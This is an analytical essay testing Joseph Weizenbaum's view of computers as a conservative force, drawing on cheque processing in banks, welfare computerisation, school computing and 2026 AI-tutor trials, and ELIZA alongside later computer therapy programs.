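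Weizenbaum also left out some more ordinary possibilities. Banks could have hired more clerks, paid them better, or charged customers more for each cheque. The number of cheques written in the United States quadrupled between 1952 and 1979. A typical branch of 40 people had seven clerks, so if it had needed four times as many to do the work by hand, it would have had 28 clerks and 61 people in total. This rough calculation ignores the clerks in head offices and clearing houses, and banks were already struggling to recruit. Still, a branch with about half as many staff again would have been expensive to run, without the collapse that computer enthusiasts described or the reform that Weizenbaum hoped for.

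The best evidence that banks could have organised payments differently comes from abroad. When someone pays by cheque, the payee deposits it at their own bank, which then has to send it to the payer's bank to collect the money. In a giro system, the payer instructs their own bank to transfer money to the payee, so no paper has to be sent back. Germany's central bank started such a system in 1876 and ran it through nearly 500 branches, and the post office later made giro payments available to individuals and small firms. Quinn and Roberds judge that payments in other leading industrial countries were noticeably more streamlined than in the United States at the start of the twentieth century.

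The giro is a good example of what Weizenbaum meant by a social invention, since it changes who sends what to whom and does not require a new machine. But it was not obviously a realistic option for American bankers in the 1950s, who were looking for faster ways to process cheques. Adopting a giro also did not rule out computers, and the one the British Post Office opened in 1968 used them from the start.

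The cheque is the clearest example of what computers conserved. The magnetic numbers hardly changed its appearance, and customers could go on paying as they always had. George Mitchell, a governor of the Federal Reserve, predicted in 1965 that cheques would largely disappear within a few years. By 1979 Americans were writing 32.7 billion a year, about 86 percent of all non-cash payments. The law helped keep paper cheques moving, because a bank still had to receive the cheque itself before paying.

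By then, computers were also part of a fight over who could compete with the banks. From 1968, groups of commercial banks developed automated clearing houses, which handle regular payments such as wages and mortgages as electronic records. In California, the banks admitted savings and loan associations, their rivals for deposits, only if the rivals held an account with a member bank. The Justice Department sued two of the bank groups in 1977 and won. In 1980 Congress opened the Federal Reserve's payment services to all deposit-taking institutions and let them pay interest on cheque accounts.

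The established banks at first used the new network to protect their position, much as Weizenbaum would have expected, but they could not keep it closed. Congress changed much of the banking system five years before he told ben-Aaron that nobody had needed to change it. These changes were due mainly to lawyers, legislators and high interest rates, and much less to computers.

### Welfare and the negative income tax

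Welfare was another of Weizenbaum's examples. He thought officials could have organised it by neighbourhood and relied on human judgment, but had instead used computers to automate and centralise it. In a passage quoted by the blog World Remixed (2007), he wrote that if computers had not kept the existing system going, "perhaps someone might have thought of" removing much of the need for it, for example with a negative income tax. Under such a tax, the government pays people whose income falls below a certain level.

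The economist Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax in 1962, the Nixon administration considered the idea in 1969, and a related plan to give everyone $1,000 badly hurt George McGovern's 1972 presidential campaign. Researchers also ran trials with real families. *A Public Administrator's View* reports that the welfare administrators who dealt with these trials were only mildly interested in the possibility of a negative income tax replacing their system, and seemed to think that academic research would have little effect on real programmes. The obstacle was political. Computers had not stopped anyone from thinking of the idea, and a tax office that paid millions of people would have needed many computers itself.

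Weizenbaum made a better point about vested interests when he wrote that a large computer installation gives people a stake in keeping the programme it serves, even if good reasons for changing it accumulate later. Money was also at stake. *poverty high tech billionaires* (Eubanks, 2013) reproduces an account of how H. Ross Perot's company, Electronic Data Systems, missed the shortlist for a contract to automate one state's $3.7 billion welfare and Medicaid operation. After Perot met the governor, the company was back in the bidding. This shows how much a supplier wanted the work, but not that suppliers blocked any reform.

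Later automation sometimes changed welfare offices drastically. The Nation describes a 2004 Florida project that replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires, after which the state cut its welfare staff by 40 percent. It would be odd to call the result "nearly intact", even if the rules about who deserves help stayed the same, because the people who applied those rules are gone, along with much of the human judgment that Weizenbaum wanted to protect.

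### Who gained when cities computerised?

Nobody can observe what banks or welfare offices would have done without computers, but fieldwork can show who gains influence when a government computerises. A group at the University of California, Irvine, studied this question in a project known as URBIS, which began with case studies of local governments in the 1970s. For one of these studies, *Automating a service bureaucracy*, Kling (1977) went to Riverville, an industrial town of 170,000 people, to see how it used a computer to keep track of welfare clients.

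Riverville already had something like the neighbourhood welfare that Weizenbaum recommended. Its poorer districts had five centres where people could apply for help and staff referred them to the right agencies. But the staff themselves called for an automated system, because they wanted current information about what people needed and better coordination with other agencies.

A mayor elected in 1971 found another use for it. He had been struggling to learn what the city spent on social services and who received them. One report showed that an expensive pest-control programme had killed only 500 rats in a year. He backed a system that would report continuously, and in December 1972 he moved 35 of the 36 agencies the city supported into a single division under his own office. These agencies became the system's main users. The state welfare department, which received about a fifth of the centres'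 referrals, did not take part.

The Riverville case supports Weizenbaum's view that officials used computers to centralise welfare "along established political lines". It does not support his view that computers make reorganisation unnecessary, because the mayor also reorganised the agencies, partly to get more control than information alone had given him. Kling observed that many of the political reforms of the 1960s had proved weak and lapsed, while administrative measures such as computer systems had lasted. Weizenbaum could have used this as an example of a machine outlasting a social invention, but Kling did not claim that the computer systems had displaced the reforms.

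Kling acknowledged that he had interviewed city employees and social workers at only one point in time and could find no staff reports on how things had worked before the computer. He warned that the new mayor and cuts in federal programmes might account for changes that looked like effects of the system. In a 1978 article on the same case, he concluded that the system did little to make the agencies more efficient but helped them look well managed to the federal officials who funded them.

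The project's broader results appeared in *Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger, William Dutton, Kling and Kenneth Kraemer, based on fieldwork in 42 American cities. They tested, among other predictions, whether power would pass to technical experts. They found more support for what they called reinforcement politics, in which computing mostly serves the people who already control the local government. Kraemer and John King argued similarly in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (2006) that computing had helped reforms that already had political backing but had not brought about reform where the will was missing.

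This supports the "conservative force" claim more strongly than anything in the banking case, but the explanation is different. Weizenbaum thought the computer had prevented changes that institutions would otherwise have had to make. The Irvine researchers found that the people in charge decide which systems to buy and how to use them, and so tend to get systems that suit them. Their finding does not depend on guessing what would have happened without computers. It is also consistent with a mayor buying a computer to help carry out reforms.

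### Lederberg and the cotton-picker

Joshua Lederberg thought Weizenbaum gave machines too much credit for social change in general. He suggested that Weizenbaum might "still be too much a technocrat", and complained of his "oversimplifications of social movements as the immediate fruits of technical innovations". The example was Weizenbaum's account of the mechanical cotton-picker, from the same chapter as the "just in time" argument. Weizenbaum wrote that the machine reached the fields of the American South in about 1955 and soon destroyed the livelihoods of black farm workers. This, he wrote, started their mass migration to the cities, which did much to determine the course of the civil rights movement.

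Lederberg replied that there was more to the history of this migration than one machine, and the dates show he was right. The mass migration began around the First World War, and well over a million black Southerners had moved north by 1930. The cotton-picker cannot have started the migration, though it may have sped up the later part.

The banking argument is somewhat less open to this criticism, because in it Weizenbaum blamed the leaders of government and business who had embraced the computer uncritically, and did not claim that a machine had produced a social movement. Yet he made a related mistake in supposing that reform would probably have followed if a single cause, the computer, had been absent, much as he had used a single cause, the cotton-picker, to explain a long history. Lederberg also pointed out that new machines can force institutions to adapt. He expected computers that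 understood speech to make large-scale wiretapping hard to resist and to free millions of office workers from transcription, and he thought both would place heavy burdens on "the adaptability of our social institutions".

A more modest version of Weizenbaum's argument survives these objections. When an institution is under strain, the people who run it have good reason to prefer a machine that leaves them in charge to a reorganisation that might not. Once they have rebuilt the work around the machine, the other options become more expensive. Bank of America did roughly this. Nobody knows whether it would otherwise have shared out its power, hired several thousand more clerks or kept its customers waiting.

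## What do computers in schools leave unasked?

Weizenbaum's clearest example of a technological fix came from schools. When ben-Aaron asked him in 1985 about the problems of American education, he answered with a series of questions about a boy called Johnny.

### Why can't Johnny read?

Weizenbaum began by claiming that American schools were failing "miserably" at teaching language. His evidence was a headline in The Tech reporting that 800 of about 1,000 MIT freshmen had failed a writing test. He reasoned that if the school system's best students wrote so badly, people who never went to college must be worse off. This evidence is thin, since the test may simply have been hard.

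Weizenbaum then supposed that computers had come into the schools and reading scores had gone up. People would still have to ask, he said, why Johnny can't read. They might discover that Johnny comes to school hungry, or that he lives in a violent place where reading does not help him survive on the street. They would then have to ask why he is hungry when schools have breakfast and lunch programmes, and the answer might be that "we used to, but we don't any more". Weizenbaum also asked why there was so much poverty in the big cities, why classes were so large, and why half of the country's science and mathematics teachers were underqualified and working on emergency certificates. His last point was that the United States gave education a much lower priority than many other things, above all the military.

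Some of these links are weaker than others. The question about Johnny was already famous from Rudolf Flesch's 1955 bestseller *Why Johnny Can't Read*. Flesch blamed the way schools taught reading, not hunger or poverty, and thought they should teach children to sound out letters. Weizenbaum did not consider teaching methods, but if Flesch was right, a school could help Johnny a good deal without changing American society.

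The link about meals is an exaggeration. Congress cut the federal subsidies for school meals in 1981, but the breakfast and lunch programmes survived. The figure for teachers also seems too high. *A Nation at Risk*, a federal commission's report from 1983, said that half of the newly employed teachers of mathematics, science and English were not qualified to teach those subjects, a much smaller group than half of all teachers. The federal government pays for the military, while states and local districts pay for most of schooling, so a smaller defence budget would not automatically have paid for Johnny's breakfast.

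Weizenbaum could have answered that he was only showing how to ask. He said that people "might discover" these things, and the method works just as well if they discover something else. But each "why" in his chain leads to a problem that fewer people in a school can do anything about. A head teacher can buy computers but cannot end poverty or cut the defence budget. It would be unfair to accuse her of avoiding causes she has no power over, though the accusation does fit the legislators and officials who decide how much money schools get.

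### What if the computer works?

Most importantly, Weizenbaum insisted that a rise in reading scores would not settle whether schools should use computers. Most critics of school computers say that they don't work, which a good trial can refute, but Weizenbaum's objection applies even if they do work.

Weizenbaum's objection has a modest and an ambitious version. In the modest version, an improvement in Johnny's reading scores does not explain why he had trouble, and he is still hungry. Hunger is bad for a child whether or not he can read, so someone should ask about it even after his scores improve. This is surely right and does not need an experiment to prove it.

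Weizenbaum's more ambitious claim is that having computers in schools makes people less likely to ask about problems such as poverty. He said it was "much more comfortable" to flood the schools with some device and then sit back and say, "You see, we are doing something about it." This is a claim about how people behave, but he gave no example of a school board that had stopped looking into poverty after it bought computers.

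A device can also deal with a cause. If Johnny can't read because he is short-sighted, glasses are the right answer. If he can't read because his teacher has 35 other pupils and no time to listen to him, a program that listens and corrects him might supply part of what he lacks, but it would also make the large class easier to tolerate. So one can't tell from the device alone whether it is a technological fix in Weizenbaum's sense. His point was that someone has to find out first why Johnny can't read.

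### What Weizenbaum wanted schools to teach

Weizenbaum also told ben-Aaron that schools should first give pupils a mastery of their own language, so that they could speak and write clearly and precisely. Next, pupils should find a place in their society's culture through history and literature. Mathematics, "or at least arithmetic", and the skills of observing the world came close behind. When ben-Aaron asked where ethics belonged, Weizenbaum replied that people who cannot express themselves can hardly think through a moral question, and that history, literature and politics supply the examples.

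Weizenbaum did not count computing among the main objectives of schools. He believed that what schools taught about computers was either wrong or something a reasonably educated person could pick up in a few weeks. He said a school system that met its main objectives might think about introducing something new, but he warned against experimenting on whole generations of children.

Taken literally, this order of priorities would keep new methods out of the failing schools that need them most. If a program did teach children to write clearly, it would serve Weizenbaum's own first priority. His worry about scale is easier to defend, because children go to school only once, and a mistake in every classroom would leave no other children to compare them with. A trial in a few dozen classrooms would let failing schools try a new method while limiting the harm from a mistake and leaving other children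 for comparison.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and educator at MIT, made the best-known case for giving children computers. In *Mindstorms* (1980) he agreed that most educational software was poor. It drilled children with exercises, in effect programming them, whereas he wanted children to program the computer themselves. He had helped create the Logo language for this purpose.

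In Logo a child gives instructions to a "turtle", which draws a line as it moves. To draw a square, the child has to work out that the turtle must go forward and turn 90 degrees, four times. If the turtle draws something else, the child can walk through the steps, find the mistake and correct it. Papert thought that children would learn mathematics this way much as they learn French by living in France, and would come to see an error as something to fix rather than a sign that they were stupid.

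Papert answered his critics in a 1987 essay, *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*. He used the term "technocentric thinking" to mean treating the machine as the thing that matters most, for example by asking what effect "the computer" has on children's minds. He compared this to asking whether wood makes good houses, when the result depends on the design and the builders. He argued that what children get from Logo likewise depends on the whole culture of the classroom.

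Papert and Weizenbaum both objected to starting with the computer. But Papert's criticism also applies to Weizenbaum, who told ben-Aaron that "the computer" had always been a conservative force, without distinguishing a drill program from a turtle. A child who writes and corrects instructions is practising the precise expression that Weizenbaum put first. Weizenbaum himself compared programming to writing in the interview, saying that programmers and writers both discover gaps in their knowledge as they work.

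Papert's position is weak because it is hard to prove wrong. Supporters can credit Logo when a class does well and blame the classroom culture when it does badly. Weizenbaum had accused the historian Melvin Kranzberg of cheating in the same way about technology in general. Logo also does nothing for a child who is too hungry to concentrate.

### Skills and Bildung

In the 1987 debate in Der Spiegel, Weizenbaum complained that for 25 years people had promised that computer teaching programs could do everything, and that these promises had proved to be illusions. Klaus Haefner, his more hopeful opponent, partly agreed. He said the programs' promoters had promised Bildung, a German word for education that also forms a person's judgment and character. Haefner said computers could not provide that, but had been very good at teaching skills.

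Haefner then said that, ironically, the skills computers teach best are those they will soon perform better and faster than people. Stanford University's early programs gave children good practice in arithmetic, but soon afterwards cheap pocket calculators could do the same arithmetic instantly.

This goes too far as an argument against teaching skills, because someone who cannot do arithmetic will not notice when they have typed the wrong number into a calculator. But it does raise the question of what the teaching is for, which is where Weizenbaum wanted schools to begin. It applies more strongly to today's AI tutors, which can usually do every exercise they set.

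Weizenbaum's own example of what lies beyond skills was a woman on the subway who used a movement of her hand to comfort her small child after a fall. He said she was teaching the child what it means to be human and to love, and asked how anyone would teach that to a computer. Haefner replied that her behaviour belonged to the culture in which the child was growing up. Neither suggested how to measure such learning, and researchers evaluating computers in schools have mostly measured skills.

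### One Laptop per Child in Peru

The largest test of Papert's ideas came two decades later with One Laptop per Child, a project that Nicholas Negroponte of MIT launched in 2005. It designed a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries and drew heavily on Papert's view that children learn by making things. Peru became its biggest customer, buying more than 800,000 machines at around $200 each.

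Julian Cristia and colleagues evaluated the programme in *Technology and Child Development* (2012), using 319 primary schools in rural Peru that were randomly assigned to receive laptops or go without. The laptops raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. After about 15 months, pupils with laptops did no better in mathematics or language, but they did somewhat better on tests of general reasoning, such as completing visual patterns.

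In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Santiago Cueto and colleagues later followed a larger group of 531 schools through ten years of official records. They found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or going to university, and some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools moved up through the grades more slowly. The pupils became better at using computers. Their teachers, who had received only some training, made little use of the laptops in class.

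Papert's defenders could say that Peru supplied laptops without enough people who knew how to teach with them. That is a fair reading of the results, though it does not help a ministry that has already paid for the laptops. Because the laptops did not raise scores, critics can fault the program without relying on Weizenbaum's harder claim, that the "why" remains even when the device works. The AI tutors of 2026 are a better test of that claim because some of them do work.

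### Do AI tutors teach?

An AI tutor is an AI assistant set up to explain, ask questions and give practice. Schools and universities have adopted AI tutors without waiting for proof that they help. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, wrote that every university and every instructor is "running their own experiment" with AI, without clear guidance and in a way that makes general lessons hard to draw. This is close to what Weizenbaum warned against. Three randomised trials published in 2026 provide better evidence, although their results differ greatly.

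The most favourable trial comes from Sierra Leone. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in June, and Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives the details. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini was set to guide pupils with questions, and gave direct solutions in only 2.1 percent of its messages.

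The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread, and a gain of this size would move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of 60 percent of it. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google also equated the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large because, by the same arithmetic, a typical pupil there gains only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. Weizenbaum would have wanted to know why pupils there learn so little in a year of school.

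The pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most. The effect grew by almost 0.2 for each standard deviation by which a pupil started ahead. If this pattern holds evenly across the class, a pupil who began one standard deviation below the average gained only about 0.06. Google suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading were among the barriers. A tutor that teaches through written messages is least useful to a child like Johnny, who can't read.

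The Tennessee trial was longer and had more modest results. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools over two school years. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Pupils used them during daily remedial mathematics sessions, in groups of about four to eight with a teacher or specialist. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools also included some practice software.

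The Khan Academy pupils gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded the platform, bases his reading on another figure from the same paper, 0.14. This is the estimated effect of taking part actively for a full year, whereas the lower figures also count pupils who had left the remedial sessions, often because they had improved. Both estimates are legitimate, but neither shows that the AI tutor was responsible. Oreopoulos and Low point out that earlier research found similar gains from the same platform without AI.

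Their records of what pupils typed suggest why. Almost all pupils (96 percent) tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the exercises where they had made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on a suggested prompt, or things like "idk". Khan Academy's leaders had admitted that the tutor was "a non-event" for most students.

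An AI tutor seems to have harmed students at a large American public university. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower for students with access to the tutor, and participation on the university's online learning system was 0.90 lower. The losses appeared to be larger among students whose parents had not been to college. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 lower, but the evidence for this was weaker. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, omits the 0.29 figure.

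Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor drew students away from existing learning activities without teaching them more. Grades measure learning imperfectly because they can also reflect coursework and participation, but the explanation fits an earlier trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low summarise. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams taken without it, while a version that only gave guidance avoided this harm.

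### Why the results differ

A tutor's ability to explain things probably doesn't account for the difference between good and bad results. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate entrance exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who could use an ordinary AI assistant while studying an unfamiliar topic scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and they kept the advantage a week later. But their essays hardly improved, which matters if one agrees with Weizenbaum that clear writing comes first.

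How students use the tutor seems to matter more. In a companion experiment in Tennessee, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found the most encouraging signs of lasting learning when the AI was part of a routine that required pupils to master an exercise before moving on (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026). In Sierra Leone, too, the teacher built the lesson around the tutor, and pupils did not have to decide whether to ask it for help.

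The strongest evidence for the teacher's role comes from universities. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design their own uses of AI for their classes. The instructors built tutors, practice exams and role-plays in which students questioned simulated clients. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with Liu's trial to this freedom to design. They may be right, but the two trials also differed in their subjects and in how they measured learning, and Li's trial was too small to show which designs worked. The researchers also excluded classes where students could have used AI in the exam, which was sensible but not planned in advance.

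This result is a problem for Weizenbaum's order of inquiry, in which the computer comes last. Instructors in the 19-university trial started with AI and had to find a use for it, and their students learned more. An instructor who knows her class can apparently begin with a solution and still find a real problem for it. But in the trial she could not have proposed smaller classes or another teaching assistant instead. The trial shows that AI was better than no AI, but not whether it was the best use of the money and effort.

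### Does buying the tool displace anything?

The trials were designed to test whether a tutor teaches, not whether buying it stops people from dealing with underlying causes. In Sierra Leone and Tennessee, the researchers compared classes or grades within the same school. This was good design, because both groups had the same building, head teacher and meals. But if a school had cancelled its breakfasts to pay for the tutor, both groups would have gone hungry, and the comparison would not have shown the harm. To test the avoidance claim, researchers would have to compare spending on teachers and meals over several years in districts that bought AI tutors and similar districts that did not.

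The trials still contain some indirect evidence about what computers displace. Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about $15 per pupil per year, or $15,000 for 1,000 pupils, which is far less than a teacher's salary. Software this cheap cannot have taken much money away from staff or food. Peru's laptops, at more than ten times the price, could have. If a cheap tutor displaces anything, it is more likely to do so by weakening the case for something expensive. Intensive human tutoring has an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, according to research reviewed by Oreopoulos and Low, but often costs several thousand dollars per pupil. Officials may find human tutoring easier to turn down when they can point to a $15 alternative.

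So far, the tutors have not made staff unnecessary. One of the original Tennessee schools had the software but too few staff to run the sessions, so its remedial programme stopped functioning and the researchers had to drop the school from the study. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports that pupils used an AI reading tutor more when a person supported them, although Oreopoulos and Low report that the extra use did not raise achievement. Some schools are also resisting the replacement of teachers with software. An official in one district told LA School Report that when a pupil needs an intervention, "it has to come from a human teacher".

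Sierra Leone is a partial counterexample to the avoidance claim, because its government addressed a basic cause of poor schooling before the AI arrived. In 2018 it began spending more than a fifth of its annual budget on abolishing school fees, and enrolment surged. Qualified teachers remained scarce, and the government now sees technology as one way to close the gap. This resembles the case of the banks and their cheques, where the machine came in when there was too much work for the staff. Nobody knows yet whether the government will train fewer teachers because of the technology.

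Google insists that its programme "is not a technological fix", on the grounds that teachers planned the lessons and pupils worked together. That answers the charge that Google simply handed out a device. But Weizenbaum used the term differently, and would have asked whether anyone was changing the causes of the difficulty. The shortage of teachers was the same after the eight weeks as before.

The Tennessee trial is a small example of how the question can shift. Around two thirds of the pupils qualified for free or reduced-price school meals, so many of them came from families similar to Johnny's. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is engagement, and that AI tutoring will fulfil its promise only if schools get students to use it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to start automatically during practice. These are reasonable responses from people who study or build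 tutors, but they replace the question of why a child is behind in mathematics with why he doesn't click on the tutor. Both questions may have the same answer. The researchers paraphrase one pupil as asking Khanmigo just to give the solution, because the exercise was already marked wrong and there was no point in doing it again.

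## Should a program do the work of a psychotherapist?

Weizenbaum was willing to let researchers keep developing computers for schools, but he opposed psychotherapy by computer altogether. He believed it would do harm even if it relieved patients' symptoms. His own program, ELIZA, had encouraged some of the psychiatrists who disagreed with him.

### How ELIZA kept a conversation going

ELIZA worked from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. With its best-known script, DOCTOR, it replied roughly like a therapist who followed the American psychologist Carl Rogers and left most of the talking to the patient. Weizenbaum (1966) describes in *ELIZA* how the program looks for a keyword in what the user types and uses a decomposition rule to break the sentence into pieces. A reassembly rule then builds a reply from some of those pieces and some stock words.

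In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user complains about men and then types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The keyword is "my". The program changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and splits the sentence at "your". The reassembly rule keeps "your" and everything after it, so the reply is "Your boyfriend made you come here".

The program also stores that piece of the sentence. Later the user says that her father is afraid of everybody, and then types the single word "Bullies". The script has no rule for this word, so the program retrieves the stored piece, puts a stock opening in front of it, and asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The question looks like that of a perceptive therapist who has connected the two men. Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, explains that the program was only prompting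 her with a topic it had stored because she had introduced it with "my".

Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can get away with seeming to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. The patient then supplies the knowledge and most of the meaning. One of the main aims in designing DOCTOR was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing the program's misunderstandings.

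### What did the users believe?

ELIZA's most famous user was Weizenbaum's secretary. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) writes that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then asked him to leave the room. In 1967 he told the story as evidence of how well the program kept up its illusion.

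By 1976 he found such reactions alarming. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him recalling that he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. He wrote that he had not realised that a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The secretary's request is poor evidence of a delusion. Someone typing about her private life has good reason to want her employer out of the room, whatever she thinks of the program. Weizenbaum had also told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were really talking to one, and never to drop the role. He noticed that the program's replies quickly got worse when they did drop it. A person who follows these instructions well will therefore look much like someone confiding in a machine.

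The historian Sarasin (2022) describes what the users believed but notes that one has to take Weizenbaum's word for it. This caution is justified, because Weizenbaum offered a few stories and no study of his users. The stories may still be true, because many people have since become attached to chatbots without anyone telling them to play a part.

Historians have also questioned whether Weizenbaum meant to build a chatbot. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that he wanted a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret what a machine types. The evidence includes the full title of Weizenbaum's ELIZA paper, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. The writer Pamela McCorduck, who had interviewed Weizenbaum, reported instead that he intended to simulate or caricature a therapist's conversation with a patient.

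Both could be true, since a caricature can be useful in research. Weizenbaum had been interested in such illusions since at least 1962, when he published *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, an article about a simple board-game program. He later joked that the article had established his status as "a charlatan or con man", but pointed out that he had explained the trick. He did not offer ELIZA as a treatment, and nobody tested it in a clinic.

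### "Several hundred patients an hour"

In his book, Weizenbaum listed the reactions to DOCTOR that had shocked him. The blog post *more from point of inflection* (2021) reproduces the first, that some practising psychiatrists seriously believed the program could grow into "a nearly completely automatic form of psychotherapy". Weizenbaum had taken for granted that helping someone with emotional problems requires sharing in that person's experience of those problems and understanding them through empathy.

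Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist whose model of paranoia Weizenbaum had criticised in 1972, was the leading advocate of computer therapy. The two men had once been on good terms. Colby had advised Weizenbaum on SLIP, the programming system Weizenbaum later used for ELIZA, and Weizenbaum thanked him in print in 1963.

Colby had his own program, which he did intend for patients. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) announced it in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, a month after Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA appeared. *Can A.I. Treat Mental Illness?* quotes their forecast that "several hundred patients an hour could be handled by a computer system". They did not expect the system to replace therapists, who would help design and run it and could reach far more people than in individual sessions. If the method proved beneficial, they wanted to offer it to hospitals and psychiatric centres short of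 therapists.

Colby's program was a technological fix in the strict sense. The social problem was that many people needed therapy and few could get it, partly because of how many therapists the country trained, what they charged, and how the country ran its mental hospitals. The program would have treated more patients without changing any of these causes. Colby's reasoning was similar to the banks' reasoning about cheques.

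A program that did a psychotherapist's work would be a technological fix for the shortage of therapists, but it would not necessarily be one for the patient, because a program that taught a depressed man to question the thoughts that keep him depressed might deal with one of the causes of his depression.

Colby also replied to the charge that computer therapy was dehumanising. In 1967 he argued that herding thousands of patients into mental hospitals was already dehumanising, and that computers offered a chance to treat them more humanely. This is a strong reply, because a patient on a crowded ward whom no therapist had time to see would not have given up a human relationship by typing to a program. Weizenbaum could have answered that the crowded wards needed to change, but that would not have helped the patient in the meantime.

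### Lobotomy and the meaning of "cure"

John McCarthy's review of *Computer Power and Human Reason* sharpened the disagreement. According to Weizenbaum's reply, both men thought psychotherapy was sometimes worth doing, and McCarthy saw no objections to a machine doing it if it cured people, except those that came from left-wing politics.

Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders. He asked what harm it did to the patient, and to the surgeon as well. He believed that therapy by machine would change people's idea of what a human being is, and that this change would be "prohibitively costly to human culture". He thought nobody should ever encourage a patient to regard himself as a mere object, and he feared that computer therapy "necessarily" did so. He therefore could not see how it could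 cure anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word.

The lobotomy example is fair as a point about the word "cure". Some patients became calmer after the operation but lost much of their initiative and feeling, and a doctor who recorded only their agitation would have counted them as successes. But McCarthy could have accepted this and asked for better records, since relatives and doctors could see the damage if they looked for it. The example is therefore a reason to measure more than symptoms, but it gives no evidence that talking to a program does comparable damage. A patient can also stop using a program, whereas a lobotomy is irreversible.

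Weizenbaum's fear that patients will see themselves as objects is more original, but he goes too far in saying this "necessarily" happens. People take antidepressants and work through self-help books without coming to see themselves that way. He accepted that a surgeon has to treat a patient partly as an object during an operation, so he needed to explain why a program was worse.

Weizenbaum's own observations of ELIZA seem to show a different mistake. Its users treated a machine as a person, so they were wrong about the machine, not about themselves. The two mistakes could be connected if people who are satisfied with ELIZA's kind of understanding come to think there is no other kind. Weizenbaum may have meant something like this, but he did not say so in his reply to McCarthy.

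In the book, Weizenbaum makes an argument that does not depend on how patients see themselves. *The Limits of Computation* quotes a passage in which he grants that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may sometimes get them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". If his objection is to the basis of the judgment, evidence that patients recover cannot refute it. But he would then need to give a depressed person a reason to care more about the basis of the treatment than about getting better.

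Buchanan saw that much of this depended on what "dehumanized" means. He wrote that even if computers could never fully understand people, using them in place of people might still be moral and profitable for some purposes, and that deciding this required a clearer idea of what it means to treat someone as a whole person. In an email to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) said the review was deep enough to need considerable thought and a carefully written answer, and regretted that he would not find time to write one. He had answered McCarthy's angrier review at length, but he left Buchanan's objection, the most useful one to his case, unanswered.

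Lederberg, who was otherwise critical, agreed with Weizenbaum that compassion and judgment draw on a lifetime of being human, especially on "having shared love". But he added that we should hold the people we trust for moral guidance to the same standard. This matters for therapy because Weizenbaum compared the program with a therapist who understands the patient, but some therapists are tired, careless or unkind. Lederberg also thought a complex program should count as an experiment that only experience could validate. Researchers have since tried many therapy programs on patients.

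### Do therapy programs help?

Decades later, Colby still introduced himself, in *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, as a psychiatrist interested in using computers for what he called talk-therapy. By then, most such programs used cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to notice and test the thoughts and habits that keep them unwell. It suits a computer better than Rogers's approach because much of it consists of lessons and exercises.

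In an early trial, the psychologist Paulette Selmi and her colleagues randomly assigned 36 people with depression to a computer program, a human therapist or a waiting list. Psychiatric Times reports that the program and the therapist were both very effective, while the people on the waiting list had not improved after six weeks or at a follow-up two months later. Each group had only about a dozen people, too few to show that the program was as good as the therapist.

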